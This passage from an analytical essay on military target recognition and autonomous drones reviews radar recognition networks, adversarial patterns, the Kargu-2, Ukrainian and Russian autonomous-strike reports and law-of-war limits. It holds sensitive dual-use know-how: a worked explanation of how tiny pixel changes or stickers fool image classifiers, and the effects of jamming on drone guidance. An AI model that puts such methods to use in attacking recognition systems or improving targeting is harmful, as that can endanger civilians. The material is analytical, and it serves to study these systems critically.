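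In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had their network predict structure, such as the contrast between neighbouring areas, rather than pixels. They measured this structure at six sizes, and adding artificial speckle changed the measurements about a hundredth as much as it changed the pixels. Predicting structure helped most when labels were scarcest. With one labelled image of each MSTAR vehicle, it raised accuracy from 71.7 to 93.4 per cent.

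This would be very useful to an army that has a single good image of a new enemy vehicle. The network's headline score, 98.4 on ATRNet-STAR, needs more caution. Its pretraining collection of about 320,000 images included 68,091 from ATRNet-STAR itself. These had no labels and did not include the test images, but they were taken in the same five places. The score is therefore a good measure of how well the network distinguishes 40 vehicles in those places, but a poor guide to how well it would do so elsewhere.

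Engineers can also get more images through simulation, by building a computer model of a missile launcher and calculating its radar image from any angle, or by generating artificial pictures from real ones. The pretraining collection for SARATR-X-v2 contained more than 21,000 simulated images. Liu and colleagues warn that simulated images still differ from real ones in background, reflections and speckle. Shaya found that networks readily use the background, so a network trained on simulated images could learn to recognise vehicles by features that exist only in the simulation.

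Photographs are a third source of training information. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) describes a radar network that learns to make its representation of each vehicle type similar to a summary of that type produced by a network for photographs. After training, it needs only the radar image.

### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

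So far, the differences between training and use were accidental. An enemy will add others on purpose.

Camouflage hides a target's signature or makes it resemble its surroundings. A tank under a net is also a new variant that may be missing from a neural network's training images. Tests among trees suggest how much this could reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on images of vehicles on open ground and tested them on images from the wood, seven scored between 2 and 7 per cent, little better than guessing among 40 types. The vehicles were also in a new place, so the trees' cover can't account for the whole loss.

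The other three networks were right between 20 and 28 per cent of the time. The best of them, HDANet, had also learned to mark which pixels belonged to the vehicle. The other two used the timing of the radio waves as well as the strength of the echo. Both methods help separate a vehicle from its background.

A decoy, by contrast, is meant to produce a convincing signature where there is no target. If an inflatable tank looks real on camera, software that labels it a tank has classified its appearance correctly, and more training on photographs may not help. A second sensor might, because the decoy may lack a tank's heat or radar echo. Wrecks can cause a similar problem by accident. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's models had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

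Adversarial patterns exploit the way a network adds up its evidence. Consider a very simple recogniser that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. If someone changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total changes by

$$\Delta z = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixels, each with its own weight. If every weight has a size of 0.001, changing each pixel by one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that lowers the total, lowers it by about 16. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically changes the total by about 0.13. In the earlier example, a difference of 3 was enough for a score of 0.94, so a change too small for anyone to see could reverse the answer.

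Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person. The network had given the original a score of 58 per cent for "panda", but it gave the altered version 99 per cent for "gibbon". Fooling a network with a pattern on a real object is harder, because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did it by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign, which a classifier for road signs then misread in about 85 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

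These researchers knew the inner workings of the networks they fooled, knowledge an enemy may not have. A pattern painted to fool a camera will also have little effect on a radar. Developers can defend a network by including altered images in its training, although this often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images and works best against the kinds of alteration they anticipated. They can also require matching results from several sensors, or from a series of frames taken at different angles, before the software reports a target.

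### Models that combine images and language

A classifier for 40 types of vehicle can give only 40 answers. Image-and-language models, trained on pictures together with text, don't have this limit. Some score how well a picture matches a description, so a user can search for "a truck with a crane" without collecting labelled pictures of such trucks. Others give written answers to questions about a picture.

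Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, reviewed 40 such models relevant to radar images, along with 75 models that work only with images. They compared published results without rerunning the models. Models built specifically for radar did not do significantly better on radar tasks than models trained on a mixture of radar and other images from aircraft and satellites. Chen and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of public, labelled radar images. A weapon would need to count objects, locate them precisely and distinguish similar targets, and they write that these abilities still need much more testing in the radar models.

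Boulanin and Verbruggen illustrated the limits of software in 2017 by noting that it could detect that a person was running, but not why. This is no longer true of software analysing ordinary photographs. Given a picture of a man running along a street, a current general model can point out the bus pulling away ahead of him and suggest that he is trying to catch it. No recogniser in 2017 used the rest of the scene in this way.

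But an image often does not show why a person is acting as they are. A man running towards an ambulance may be wounded, a medic or an attacker, and all three may look the same from a drone. A model can suggest the most common explanation for similar scenes, or use other information it is given, such as a radio message. To measure how often it is right, testers would need footage of people whose reasons someone had later established. The tasks that Chen and colleagues list, such as describing a scene or finding an object in it, mostly have answers that a person can see in the image. Giving a plausible explanation is therefore an advance, but it does not yet amount to a measured ability to recognise intent.

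Manson said in March 2026 that the language models in the US military's Maven system, including Anthropic's Claude, speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in images. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If the detections are no more accurate than before, processing five times as many targets leaves people with five times as many errors to catch.

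### What fits on a munition

The largest models run in data centres. A munition could send its pictures there, but the enemy may jam the link, and a missile flying at 600 miles an hour travels more than 500 metres in the two seconds it might wait for an answer. A weapon that has to work alone needs a model that fits on a small computer with limited power and cooling.

The number of weights in a network gives an estimate of how much memory it takes up. Li and colleagues mention RingMoE, a 14.7-billion-weight model for aerial and satellite images. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 29 gigabytes. Its developers also made a compressed version with a billion weights, which takes up about 2 gigabytes. ConvNeXt-Small, the network in Shaya's tests, has about 50 million weights and takes up a tenth of a gigabyte.

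A small network can be enough for a narrow task. On a standard test of finding ships in radar images, the compressed RingMoE scored 94.2 and the much smaller SARATR-X-v2 scored 94.0. The same isn't true of open questions such as why someone is running, where the general models draw on a much wider range of pictures and text. These general models come closest to overturning SIPRI's example, but they are also the hardest to fit on a munition, and the networks that do fit are of the kind that failed in new places.

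Automatic target recognition has faced obstacles besides computing power. Manson reports that it "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Pentagon staff adapted Maven's models to run on drones and trained them on a large collection of images of Chinese ships. The models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. But the models arrived late, they had to be integrated separately with each type of drone, and companies preferred to use their own software. Licata described similar trouble in 2000.

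Manson was also told that commanders would accept more risk at sea than in a city. In a war they might declare a stretch of ocean closed, give civilian ships time to leave, and use a model that can detect ships but not tell them apart. The model would then need to do little more than a Harpoon's seeker did in 1977, but civilians' safety would depend on the warning reaching them.

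## Drones that choose targets, since 2020

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that soldiers in Libya had fled from a small Turkish drone that could attack without a link to its operator. In 2025 the Pentagon was still struggling to get target recognition to work on its autonomous drones.

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish four-rotor drone that weighs about seven kilograms and carries an explosive charge into its target. In March 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli launched a counter-offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down" Haftar's retreating forces and supply convoys. It said the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

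This describes the drones' capabilities more than how they were used. The panel did not link any particular death to a Kargu-2 or establish what the operators had set the drones to look for. An operator may have picked each target on a video screen and left the software to finish the attack, which it could also do without a connection in the last few seconds. The word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets themselves, but the panel published no flight records or software to support this.

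The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's image processing and machine learning. After the report attracted attention in 2021, STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial interest in saying so. The case remains unresolved and is weak evidence that a drone chose to attack anyone.

### Three ways to divide the work

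The dispute over the Kargu-2 is about which of three arrangements its operators used.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Which object to attack | How to steer towards it |
| Approval | Whether to attack an object the software has proposed | Which objects to propose |
| Automatic selection | The search area, the types of target and the time of launch | Which object to attack |

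According to RBC-Ukraine, the company Applied Intuition has made more than 200 test flights with a drone developed in a British project with Ukrainian help. The drone's software identifies and tracks targets, but the developers say that only an operator can authorise a strike.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval achieves much. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. Experiments on automation bias show that this pressure exists. But an operator with a clear picture and enough time can still reject a false alarm, which is impossible when the drone has no link to the operator.

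When a drone selects targets automatically, a human can be on the loop, able to supervise and intervene, only while the drone has a communications link. Without a link, the human is out of the loop as soon as the search starts.

The same drone can often work in all three ways, depending on its software and settings. An investigator who finds a camera and a computer in the wreckage can therefore work out roughly what the drone could do, but may not be able to tell what its operators had set it to do.

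### Why jamming made terminal guidance common

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's front camera. During the battle for Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, FPV drones and explosives dropped from drones wounded as many as 90 per cent of the injured Ukrainian soldiers who reached a stabilisation point, according to Lawfare.

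Both armies responded by jamming the radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, and the drone loses its pilot's commands when the noise is much stronger than the signal. If both spread out freely, the ratio of their strengths at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{R_S}{R_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and $R_J$ and $R_S$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose the jammer is on a truck, the pilot is five kilometres away and both transmit with the same power. When the drone is one kilometre from the truck, the noise is 16 times as strong as the commands. At 100 metres it is about 2,400 times as strong. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control just before impact, when steering matters most. The video, which travels the other way, often fails at about the same point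 because the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill.

Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. While the video still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores that patch of the image, looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep the match in the right place in the frame. It can do this without identifying the object, so if the pilot has marked a civilian van, the drone will follow it.

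Tracking can still fail, for example when smoke or a tree hides the vehicle or when the tracked patch gradually fills with background. In a hypothetical example, a drone flies at 20 metres a second, its camera takes 30 frames a second, and the software has a one in 1,000 chance of losing the target in each frame. An attack from 100 metres away takes 150 frames, and the chance of keeping the target throughout is $0.999^{150}$, or 86 per cent. From 500 metres, it takes 750 frames and the chance falls to 47 per cent. Real errors are not independent from frame to frame, and good software can find a lost target again, but a longer approach still makes failure more likely. A strong jammer forces the pilot to hand over to the software early, when the target is small on the screen and must be tracked over a longer distance.

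Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this is the only way either side had used machine vision at scale by August 2026. One supplier of the equipment, the software company Auterion, says it has shipped more than 30,000 guidance kits to Ukraine.

Armies can counter jamming without letting software choose targets. Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin glass fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the video despite radio jamming. The fibre adds weight, can snag and limits the range, so it is least useful for targets far behind the front. A radio-controlled drone sent after those targets may lose its link long before the pilot has seen anything to mark.

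### How often the drones hit

Manufacturers and officials often say that terminal guidance multiplies the hit rate. The best-known comparison is in a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and companies.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 how many ordinary FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Later that year, Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew such drones in Ukraine, published a count of his own team's results in *War on the Rocks*.

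| Source | What it counts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds | Ukrainian FPV drones that reach their target | 20–40% |
| Jajcay | Flights that hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Jajcay | The same, including missions his team had to decline | 20–30% |
| Bondar | Attacks without automatic guidance | 10–20% |
| Bondar | Attacks with automatic guidance | 70–80% |

An army needs an average of about 6.7 drones for each hit if 15 per cent of them hit, and about 1.3 if 75 per cent do. The difference matters a great deal to Ukraine, which will build about 500,000 FPV drones a month in 2026, according to a Pentagon official's estimate quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

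Bondar's figures are estimates by people who make and use the drones, and nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Success rates also depend heavily on which missions are counted. The rate for Jajcay's team falls by about a third or more when he includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming.

Terminal guidance also can't help a drone that fails before the final approach. If 40 of every 100 drones crash, lose their link on the way or never find anything to attack, even perfect terminal guidance would produce at most 60 hits. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is easier to believe if it excludes most of the drones lost before the pilot marked a target. The software probably improves the hit rate substantially, since it addresses a common cause of failure, but a fourfold or greater improvement across all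 drones launched is doubtful.

UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government supports, gives a still higher figure of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptor drones. These attack other drones in the air, where there is less clutter than on the ground. The figure appears in a photo caption, with no indication of who measured it.

### One operator, three drones

Once software can finish an attack, a pilot can direct several drones at once instead of steering one all the way to its target. On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used three drones to destroy three targets at the same time. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while Auterion's software handled navigation, formation flying and guidance. The drones carried warheads that fire a metal slug through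 armour.

In Auterion's U.S. live-fire test of a drone swarm, a person chose what to attack, so this was terminal guidance on a larger scale. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* repeats the company's claim that no commercial supplier had shown such a strike with small, expendable drones before. Three hits on a range show that the method can work, but they give little idea of how an operator would cope with jamming, moving targets or civilians nearby. The published details come from Auterion's own announcement.

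Researchers who study people working with robots have a simple estimate of how many one person can manage:

$$N = 1 + \frac{T_n}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the time the operator spends on a robot each time it needs attention, and $T_n$ is the time the robot can then work alone. If a drone flies by itself for two minutes and its target takes a minute to check, one person can handle three drones. If the operator spends five seconds on each target, the number rises to 25. An army can raise the number of drones per operator simply by having people check less carefully, and an outside observer who counts only drones and operators won't see the difference.

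The formula assumes that the drones need attention at different times. In a simultaneous strike, all the decisions are due at once, so the operator has to make some early. If each decision takes a minute, the first approval is at least two minutes old when the operator finishes the third, and someone may have walked up to the first target in the meantime.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published a claim that drones in Ukraine had gone beyond terminal guidance. Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said at a Ukrainian embassy event that Ukrainian forces had let ten quadcopters choose and attack targets near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut in 2024.

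According to dev.ua, the quadcopters were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an onboard model searched for targets. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones had no video or other link. Human pilots later flew drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", Kokhanovskyy said in an account repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

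If the claim is true, it describes something new, according to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. The drones he had examined a few months earlier could navigate alone and keep going under jamming, but a person still chose each target. In this case, people would have chosen only the area, the time and presumably the kinds of object the model could target.

Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which suggests that the model did little to distinguish targets from anything else. People's safety therefore depended on the planners drawing the search area correctly and on nobody else entering it. A person walks about 800 metres in ten minutes, so the planners' information could be out of date before the search began.

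Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, the results were modest. If "a couple" means two, three successful drones could account for them. The other seven may have found nothing, missed or crashed. Several may also have attacked the same truck, because drones that are not linked cannot divide up targets. He did not provide the video, software or flight data that would show what the model recognised or whether it rejected anything.

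There is little other evidence against which to check Kokhanovskyy's story. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker made a similar claim, telling *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could find and attack 64 types of Russian military object and had done so on a small scale. Both claims come from companies that benefit from a reputation for advanced software.

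Kokhanovskyy's account is more credible than a sales brochure in one respect, because the test he described would have embarrassed his government. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence requires a person to verify targets. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but taken literally, that would ban the terminal guidance Ukrainian pilots use every day. The ministry's verification requirement fits Ukrainian practice better.

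His company has not repeated the test. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic concluded from the trial that keeping people in the loop must be more effective militarily. The low number of hits is consistent with that conclusion, but the company could also have stopped because of the ministry's rule. At the same event, Ukrainian officials said the government and defence companies were discussing whether to relax the rule.

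### An armoured vehicle on a Swedish range

A much better documented test took place in January 2026 on a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, Sweden, although the details only attracted attention in September. BAE Systems supplied the drone, ALMA, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. According to the Ukrainian news report *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026), the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

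*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that people drew the map defining where the drone could operate and set the other mission parameters beforehand. One of them pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot stood by to take over but did not need to.

Accounts differ on whether the drone had a radio link. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a drone with no external communications, while InternetUA reports a continuous connection during the exercise. Both could be right if the testers kept a link for safety but the software did not use it to find or rank targets. In that case, the human was on the loop in this test, but would be out of the loop if an army flew the same drone without the link.

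The Jetson Orin Nano is a small computer with at most eight gigabytes of memory, which is far too little for the largest image models but ample for a network trained on a limited set of vehicles. Ranking detected objects is also an old idea, and Bhanu described stored lists of target priorities in 1986. Such a list only requires people to decide in advance, for example, that an engineering vehicle is worth more than a truck.

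Nobody has reported any failure in the test, but one successful attack is very little evidence of reliability. The developers have not published how many flights they made, how similar the objects were or how often the software ranked them wrongly. BAE did not mention the strike in its announcement of the three-day event, which involved about 20 companies.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The strongest public evidence of deaths caused by a drone with automatic target selection comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, near a petrol station. The New York Times published Ukrainian investigators' findings on 24 August.

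By their account, an operator programmes the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. There, its software looks for a type of object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers towards one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report, says the drone crashed into a wall and the debris killed the three civilians.

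The investigators had to infer from the drones' equipment and software how much the drones did on their own. Each piece of evidence supports a different part of their conclusion.

| Clue | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them | A drone flying to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna |
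| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Software could analyse images in flight | It may have used them only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could follow its route without satellite navigation | This does not involve choosing a target |
| Code showing which objects the software was trained to attack | The drones could search for targets | Whether the software found one on the fatal flight |

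The code is the most important clue, because the others would also fit a drone that simply flew to a point on a map. Tu.no reports that Ukrainian experts could read data from unexploded drones because the Russians had not encrypted it. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones containing Nvidia computers, but the newspaper's article did not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three people, according to Meduza. The conclusion about that drone therefore depends partly on the assumption that it had the same equipment and software as the others.

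The computer alone would prove little. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. Even so, Bondar called the discovery of the Nvidia computers the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI in this way. She described the attack as the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop.

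Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to publicise such an attack, and outside experts have seen only part of the evidence. But the clues are consistent with each other, and investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July, so the drone probably carried software for selecting its own target. It is much less clear that the software selected anything that day, because the drone hit a building before it reached the tanks.

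The drone had trouble avoiding a wall on the way to its target, something a pilot would do almost without thinking. The deaths don't appear to have resulted from mistaking a person or a building for a propane tank. The operator had also left the software very little to choose, since it only had to find a tank at one petrol station, whereas a Harpy can pick any matching radar within a wide area. A person put civilians at risk by deciding to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

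Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence had already described another Russian drone, the V2U, which also carried a Jetson computer and could reportedly search for and select targets.

### Crimea and Kyiv

Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times in an interview published on 31 July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from these attacks. According to NV, Fedorov, an enthusiast for the technology, also predicted in the interview that weapons able to attack independently would be the next stage of the war and would eventually fight each other.

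A minister's statement is good evidence that the tests exist, but far less is public about them than about the Swedish one. Ukraine has not disclosed which drones it uses, what they recognise, how large an area they may search or how often they have attacked the wrong thing. It is also unclear how the tests fit the rule that a person must verify each target. The government may have made an exception for trials, or it may count choosing a military site in Crimea as verification.

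The most recent reported case is an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia used drones with an autonomous guidance system. She writes that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, using cheap parts such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer. The report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets, because "autonomous guidance" can mean only that a drone recognises landmarks and stays on course when someone jams satellite navigation.

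Russia has also begun sending jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight, about 60 to 65 of them within 48 hours, although drones are easier to shoot down by day. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city to adjust camera-based terminal guidance and checking the results in videos posted by residents. Daylight would help an ordinary camera. Luzghin says the daytime flights are also meant to frighten people, and nobody has yet published evidence from a recovered drone computer that would show which purpose mattered more.

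### Friends, decoys and wrecks

There is no confirmed report from these cases of a drone selecting a target on its own side. This is only weak evidence that the drones can avoid such attacks, because few flights are known, most were over enemy territory or a test range, and the people who could report such a failure are usually those who launched the drone.

A drone that chooses its own targets could attack its own side. Ukraine and Russia both use T-72 tanks and other Soviet-designed vehicles, and each has captured equipment from the other. Foot soldiers and most vehicles carry no friend-or-foe transponder. A camera-based recogniser has to tell whose tank it is from something like painted markings, which mud can hide and an enemy can copy. In the published accounts, the only limit Kokhanovskyy describes is the area his quadcopters searched, which would protect Ukrainian soldiers only if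 none of them were in it.

Decoys have worked in this war, including against people. In 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Russian drone operators saw them on video and passed on their positions, and the Russian navy fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. Requiring human approval would not have prevented these strikes, because the people approving them saw the same convincing images.

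People have an advantage in telling wrecks from working tanks. A pilot can circle a tank and look for open hatches, scorch marks or a crew, and may remember that another drone burned it the day before. Software trained only to recognise tanks may accept a wreck as a target if its turret is still in place. If an area contained one working tank and nine intact-looking wrecks, and the software accepted them all equally readily, nine in ten of its attacks would hit wrecks, even though it had recognised a tank every time.

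To measure these failures, testers would have to put decoys, wrecks and friendly vehicles in the search area and count what the drones attack over many flights. The Swedish test comes closest to this, because the drone had several objects to choose from, but the published accounts identify only the one it hit.

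## What the decision to attack requires beyond recognition, since 2012

A drone that dives on a burnt-out tank has recognised a tank correctly, but the decision to attack it was wrong. The law of armed conflict sets conditions for that decision, and most of them concern something other than the type of vehicle. The argument over whether software could ever meet these conditions intensified in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and, two days later, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons.

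### The legal tests

Most of the rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the main principles as binding.

- **Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
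- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions** are the steps attackers must take to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce the harm, give a warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.
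- ***Hors de combat***, French for "out of the fight", describes a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. Nobody may attack such a person unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

An attacker's mistake is not always a violation of the law, because legality depends on what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time.

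### One tank in four situations

Suppose a drone's software has correctly identified an enemy T-72, including which army owns it.

Destroying a tank that its crew have abandoned may still be lawful, because the enemy could tow it away and repair it, but attacking it again once it has burnt out brings no advantage. Whether to attack the crew is a separate decision. Soldiers who run away have not surrendered, and the law allows attacking them unless they are wounded or show that they are giving up.

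Vehicle crews have no agreed signal for surrender. In January 1991 Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets facing backwards, then turned their guns forwards when the fighting began. Some journalists called this a false surrender. The US Department of Defense later told Congress that a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender. Software could detect a reversed turret very accurately and still not determine whether the crew was surrendering.

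If the tank is parked beside a hospital, it remains a military objective and the hospital remains protected. The attacker has to estimate the harm to patients and staff, compare it with the advantage of destroying this tank now, and consider waiting until it moves.

The tank may also no longer be worth attacking, even though it looks the same as before. A ceasefire may have begun an hour ago, or the tank's battalion may have surrendered by radio.

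| Situation | What the attacker needs to know | What a sensor could show | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Whether the enemy can use it again | Open hatches, a cold engine, scorch marks | Who controls the ground, whether a recovery crew is coming |
| Surrendering | Whether the crew intend to give up | A white cloth, raised hands, where the gun points | Radio messages, any signal agreed beforehand |
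| Beside a hospital | Expected harm, military advantage, alternatives | Distance to the building, people outdoors | Patients inside, the commander's plan, other weapons available |
| No longer worth attacking | What the attack would achieve now | Position and movement | A ceasefire, a surrender elsewhere, a change of plan |

Software could receive much of the information in the last column through a data link, if somebody had collected it. Proportionality would still be difficult. Suppose 30 patients lie in the nearest ward and each has a 5 per cent chance of dying in the blast. The expected number of deaths is

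$$30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$$

and a smaller warhead that cut each patient's risk to 1 per cent would reduce it to 0.3. A computer can do this calculation well. But someone must also decide whether that risk is excessive, and the answer may differ for a tank that is shelling a village and one that has run out of ammunition. There is no common unit for patients' lives and military advantage.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, calls choosing the least harmful weapon the "easy" proportionality problem and deciding whether to attack at all the "hard" one.

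### A gun that recognised raised arms

The SGR-A1, a retired South Korean sentry gun built for the border with North Korea, came closer than other weapons to applying one of these rules, because it reportedly recognised raised arms as a sign of surrender. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without an operator's approval.

To detect arms raised in surrender, software has to find a person's arms in the image and check whether they are above the shoulders. The legal test, however, is whether the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Someone may raise his arms to climb a fence or signal to a friend, or may pretend to surrender so that he can attack, which the law forbids. Other people surrender by dropping their weapons or lying down. An unconscious soldier has the same protection from attack as someone who surrenders, without making any gesture.

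In a hypothetical example, 100 people are out of the fight and 80 of them raise their arms. A detector that recognises the gesture 95 per cent of the time would protect 76 of the 100 and miss 24. A perfect detector would still miss the 20 who did not raise their arms.

The border made the gun's task easier, since ordinary civilians are not supposed to be there. But people there do not always behave as the designers might expect. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier, Oh Chong-song, defected by driving and then running across the line at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him, which gave him little chance to stop and put his hands up.

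Surrender also requires somebody to accept it. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut, Ruslan Anitin, pleaded by gestures with a Ukrainian drone that had been attacking his trench. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. They had to interpret gestures that no rule had defined and then find a way to take him prisoner, because a weapon that merely held its fire would have left him between two armies.

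### Can recognition replace judgement?

Sharkey and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argue that recognising a target is no substitute for a person's judgement. Their case has four premises:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on circumstances that can change until the moment of impact.
2. Software cannot judge those circumstances reliably.
3. A person must therefore judge them, with enough time and information to do it properly.
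4. Even a machine that judged well should not decide to kill people.

Circumstances can change before a strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

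Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, responded to such arguments in 2013 by saying that people can make the judgement before launch. A commander can limit the weapon to a short period and to tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. He also suggested setting a cautious limit on expected civilian harm in advance.

How well this works depends on how quickly the place changes. Suppose a commander checks a desert track that one civilian vehicle uses every two hours on average. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance that none has come after $t$ hours is

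$$P = e^{-t/2}$$

which is 92 per cent after ten minutes, 61 per cent after an hour and 5 per cent after six hours. On a road with one vehicle a minute, the chance is down to 37 per cent after a single minute. Schmitt's reply is therefore strong for a missile that searches briefly in an empty place and weak for a munition that circles over a road all afternoon.

The Red Cross would let armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, within limits on place, duration and scale. A tank is much less likely than a bus to have become a civilian object since the commander checked. The dispute over attacks on equipment is therefore mostly about how strict the limits should be.

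**Reliability.** In 2012 Sharkey argued that robots lacked the sensors and common sense to tell civilians from fighters, and that the law does not define a civilian precisely enough to turn the definition into a program. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones. He argued that a robot can hold its fire until it is sure because it does not have to protect itself, and that it does not act from fear or revenge. He cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating noncombatants. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its rules.

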